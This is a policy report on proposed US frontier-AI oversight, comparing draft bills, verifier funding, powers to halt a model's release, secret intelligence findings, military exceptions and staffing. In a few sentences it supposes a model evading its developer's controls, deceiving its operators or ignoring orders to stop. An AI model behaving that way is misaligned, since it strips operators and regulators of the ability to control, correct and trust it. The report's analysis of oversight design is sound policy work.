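In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition rules out direct payment for a favorable result, but evaluators would still know that a lab could replace them the next year. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger rule, in which labs pay into a common fund, the regulator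 assigns verifiers at random, and someone repeats a sample of their tests.

Random assignment works only if there are enough good verifiers, and very few organisations could do the job at present. Verifiers would also need protection from lawsuits, since a lab could bankrupt a small non-profit by suing it over a report that delayed a product. PolicyRisk reports that the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broad immunity, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That would make verifiers more willing to report problems, but careless ones would have little to fear from the courts, so the power to withdraw a licence would matter more.

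Who counts as a large developer matters too. The June draft covered companies with revenues above $500 million, which would miss a lab that spends billions on a powerful model and sells nothing. The July bill added a test based on spending that would cover such a lab, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### Published criteria and a judge

The proposals differ most over the power to stop a model. Under the June draft, if a verifier finds a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general can go to court. A Senate draft from September would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A narrower House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous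 Activity*).

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and officials would have to prove it to a court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* concludes that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

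The bill angered many safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite part of it. Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because Fable 5 had been taken offline in June through a private letter, without a hearing. But "imminent" is a poor test for a danger that may appear only weeks after release, once people have had time to find ways around the safeguards.

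A statute could set different standards of proof for a short halt and a permanent ban. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost the country $20 billion, that a two-week halt would cost the lab $200 million, and that two weeks would be enough to find out whether the model is dangerous. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 percent (0.2 ÷ 20). If a permanent ban would cost $10 billion, the chance has to be above 50 percent. These invented figures illustrate why one standard can't suit both. A regulator could halt a release for 14 days on its own written finding, under published criteria, and then have to persuade a judge to extend the halt.

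A rule that ends the halt automatically would also shift the burden of delay to the government, which would have to act before the halt expired. Anthropic, by contrast, had to wait 27 days for a temporary order against the government.

### Checks from outside the executive branch

All these arrangements could fail unnoticed if nobody outside the executive branch could examine them. Congress can do so by summoning officials and lab leaders. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies after the November elections, expects congressional oversight to increase in the coming year. It warns companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. A lab that promised at the White House to be audited may therefore have to explain to a committee why it hasn't been.

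Inspectors general, the internal investigators of US federal agencies, can read classified files and report to Congress. They could check whether a security agency passed on what it knew about a model. But a president can dismiss them, so they are a better check on an agency than on the White House.

Whistleblowers often know about a problem first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections among the main provisions of the June draft. These protections would be most useful if they covered everyone who works with a model, not only safety staff, and let employees speak to verifiers and examiners as well as officials in Washington.

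States could be a check on the federal government. In banking, federal examiners corrected state examiners who worried too much about the local economy. In AI, federal officials may worry most about the industry's success, so states might have to correct them. California may be too protective of its labs to do this, but most other states have less to lose.

The June draft would have restricted state laws on frontier models for three years. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed. The June draft's enforcement rule offers a possible compromise. Congress could set one national technical standard and still let any state attorney general ask a court to enforce it. Labs would then face a single set of rules,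 and states could act if the federal government ignored a breach.

### The proposals side by side

The last row of the table combines the lines described above.

| Arrangement | Who tests, and with whose money | Who can block a model | What officials and the public learn | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in December 2026 | CAISI and security agencies, with public money | Commerce, through export controls; otherwise labs agree to wait | Officials see results; the testing framework is secret | A court, if the lab finds grounds to sue |
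| June House draft and July FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | A court, when an attorney general asks | Labs publish safety reports; freedom-of-information requests can't reach verifiers' reports | The court |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom labs may pay | Commerce, if it proves an imminent catastrophe | Evaluators report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours | The court |
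| November framework | Embedded federal examiners; funding left open | Left open | The hazard scale is public | Left open |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups; funding left open | Left open | Labs disclose risks and report incidents | Left open |
| The lines combined | Examiners and randomly assigned verifiers, paid through a levy | The regulator for 14 days, then a court | Criteria, decisions and objections are public; attack details are secret | A judge who can read the secret evidence |

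Cantwell's framework and the November framework both leave gaps, as statements of principle normally do. Two of the gaps they share concern who can block a model and who reviews that decision, and these are where close ties between the state and AI labs would do the most damage.

### A secret finding that should stop a release

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss a trick that makes an unreleased model attack power grids. The finding is a strong reason to halt the release, but publishing it would reveal that the NSA can read the hackers' messages.

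The NSA would send the finding to a few cleared people at the regulator, who would order a 14-day halt. The public notice would give the type of hazard and its level on the published scale, but not the source. During the halt, the NSA would try to turn the secret finding into an ordinary test, as weapons scientists did when they wrote a list of warning signs for Anthropic. If the lab's own staff can reproduce the finding from a short description, it no longer depends on secret evidence, and everyone can debate it as they would any other result.

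If they can't reproduce it, a judge has to decide on evidence that the lab may not see. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government's case, and a lab could have similar help. This arrangement is worse than an open hearing but much better than a private letter.

The lines work less well if the NSA doesn't report what it finds. It might want to use the same technique against another country's power grid, and nobody outside the agency would know what it had withheld. A law could require the NSA to report such findings, and an inspector general could later check its reports against its files, but by then the model might have been on sale for a year.

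### A model the military wants and the regulator would stop

Whether the armed forces can safely use a model that a regulator objects to depends largely on the reason for the objection. If the danger is that criminals could get past the model's safeguards, military use might still be safe on a closed network with vetted users. If the model deceives its operators or ignores orders to stop, military use may be more dangerous than a public release. A regulator should therefore state which uses its order covers, instead of approving or rejecting the model as a whole.

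The November framework would make the Pentagon's own purchases safer. AI for high-risk missions would first need a documented risk assessment and independent testing, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability. Legal protections designed for makers of ordinary military equipment can now shield AI companies when their models fail. Disclosure would be easier to enforce if labs were sure that honesty wouldn't count against them, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives them reason to doubt it.

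Testing alone doesn't settle who decides when the regulator objects to a model that the generals still want. A civilian AI regulator is unlikely to get a permanent veto over the armed forces, and it probably shouldn't have one during a war. A more realistic rule would let the president override the regulator in a signed order that gives reasons, expires after perhaps 90 days and goes to the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress. The model might still be used, but the president would be personally responsible for the choice, and committee members from both parties would know about it.

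The lines are most likely to fail here. A president who wants the model could also press the regulator to withdraw its objection. There would then be no objection to override, so Congress would see no order. The regulator should therefore send its original finding to the committees on the day it makes it.

### A country with too few experts

Separating agencies works only if the government can staff them. If a country had 12 people who could properly test a frontier model, three agencies would get four each, and there might be no agency with experts in both biology and hacking. One agency with all 12 would be much more competent but would have conflicting duties.

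The country could keep the experts together while the regulator, the security agency and the government's buyers make their decisions separately. All 12 experts would work for one technical service, which would send the same report to all three bodies on the same day. The regulator would hire the experts and control their promotions, since the evidence on divided loyalties suggests that careers matter more than where people work. The security agency could borrow experts for an emergency but couldn't punish them for an unwelcome result.

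The country could also borrow experts from abroad. A government with one national lab has a reason to be lenient with it, much like a state examiner who worries about local banks, and foreign testers don't share that reason. But they might want to learn the lab's secrets, so the countries would have to agree on what information the testers could take home.

A country without its own lab depends on access to models that other countries' companies control. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unknown whether the White House's testing framework stops labs from sharing models with other governments. If it does, even a well-organised regulator in a small country may have nothing to test before release, and would have to trust the results that the US government chose to share.

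### The invented lab again

On Monday, the lab from the beginning of this report finds an intruder using an engineer's account near its model weights. On Thursday, it learns that its new model can take over a water treatment plant.

With the lines in place, the lab's two cleared employees call the security agency on Monday and learn whose tools the intruder used. The embedded examiner learns that an intrusion happened and which servers it reached, but not how the agency recognised the tools. The FRONTIER Act would require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. If the intrusion counts as an incident, the formal report would be due on Thursday.

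On Tuesday the security agency wants to leave the servers connected for two more days so that it can watch the intruder and find the engineer's handler. The examiner's office wants them disconnected at once. They are in conflict because they are separate agencies; a single agency would have settled the matter internally, perhaps in favour of counterintelligence. The parties need a rule written beforehand. For example, the lab disconnects anything that could expose the weights unless the security agency asks in writing for a delay of no more than 24 hours and tells the regulator.

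On Thursday the examiner sees the test result at the same time as the testers. The examiner's superiors, who work elsewhere and don't know the lab's engineers, order a 14-day halt. They also ask the security agency whether the intruder got the weights, because a halt doesn't protect against a thief who already has the model. The agency's answer determines how urgently water companies need a warning, which CISA can send without waiting for a decision on the release. The Pentagon, which has ordered the model, learns the result the same day but has no vote.

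The week would go differently under Anthropic's draft. The danger would be on the list because it comes from a cyberattack. But an evaluator outside the lab would first have to complete an assessment, and would then have up to 72 hours to report. Commerce would have to show that the release threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion, and that the threat was imminent. The government's lawyers might succeed, since poisoned water could harm a whole town. The lab's lawyers would reply that nobody is known to be planning such an attack. If the launch was due on Monday, the model could be on sale before the judge had read the filings.

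### Objections to these lines

Dividing the work among several bodies requires more of the few people who understand these models. Sharing technical staff reduces the number needed, and random checks by verifiers take fewer people than a second full set of tests. It also matters which body gets the staff first. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, much of the technical talent went to the agency that promoted nuclear power. An AI regulator that starts with lawyers and no technical staff would depend on the labs from its first day.

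Security help also gives the agency that provides it power over a lab, even when a different agency regulates that lab. Separating the two roles can't remove this power, and private firms can't replace the help because they don't have the government's intelligence. A law could weaken the agency's power by entitling every lab above a threshold to the same vetting and warnings. An inspector general would check the record for favouritism, and the agency could withdraw help only for reasons listed in the law. Officials could still put pressure on a lab in ways that are hard to detect, such as being slow to return its calls.

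Secrecy weakens the outside checks further. The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep sensitive material from the public while giving the regulator full copies, and it would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. There are good reasons for this, since a report may describe a working attack, but a campaign group can't tell whether the verifier did its job without seeing the report. Congress could require a public summary of each decision, including the verifier's objections, and release the full reports once the weaknesses they describe no longer matter. Criteria need less protection than results, and the November framework would make its hazard scale public and let anyone dispute where the levels belong.

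Lines drawn only by executive order would also be easy to erase. If the president signs an order keeping the NSA out of release decisions, the president can revoke it at any time. A statute is harder to undo, particularly if it gives the regulator its own funding and gives labs, states and public-interest groups the right to sue when officials ignore it. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody that right. Even a statute works only if officials obey it and judges act in time, and a president could leave the regulator's posts empty.

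Congress has little time left to pass a bill this year. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Republican disagreements over whether to override state laws may slow a bill down. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman, called overriding them a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared. Until a bill passes, the strongest lines on paper will be the ones the White House and the labs have drawn for themselves.
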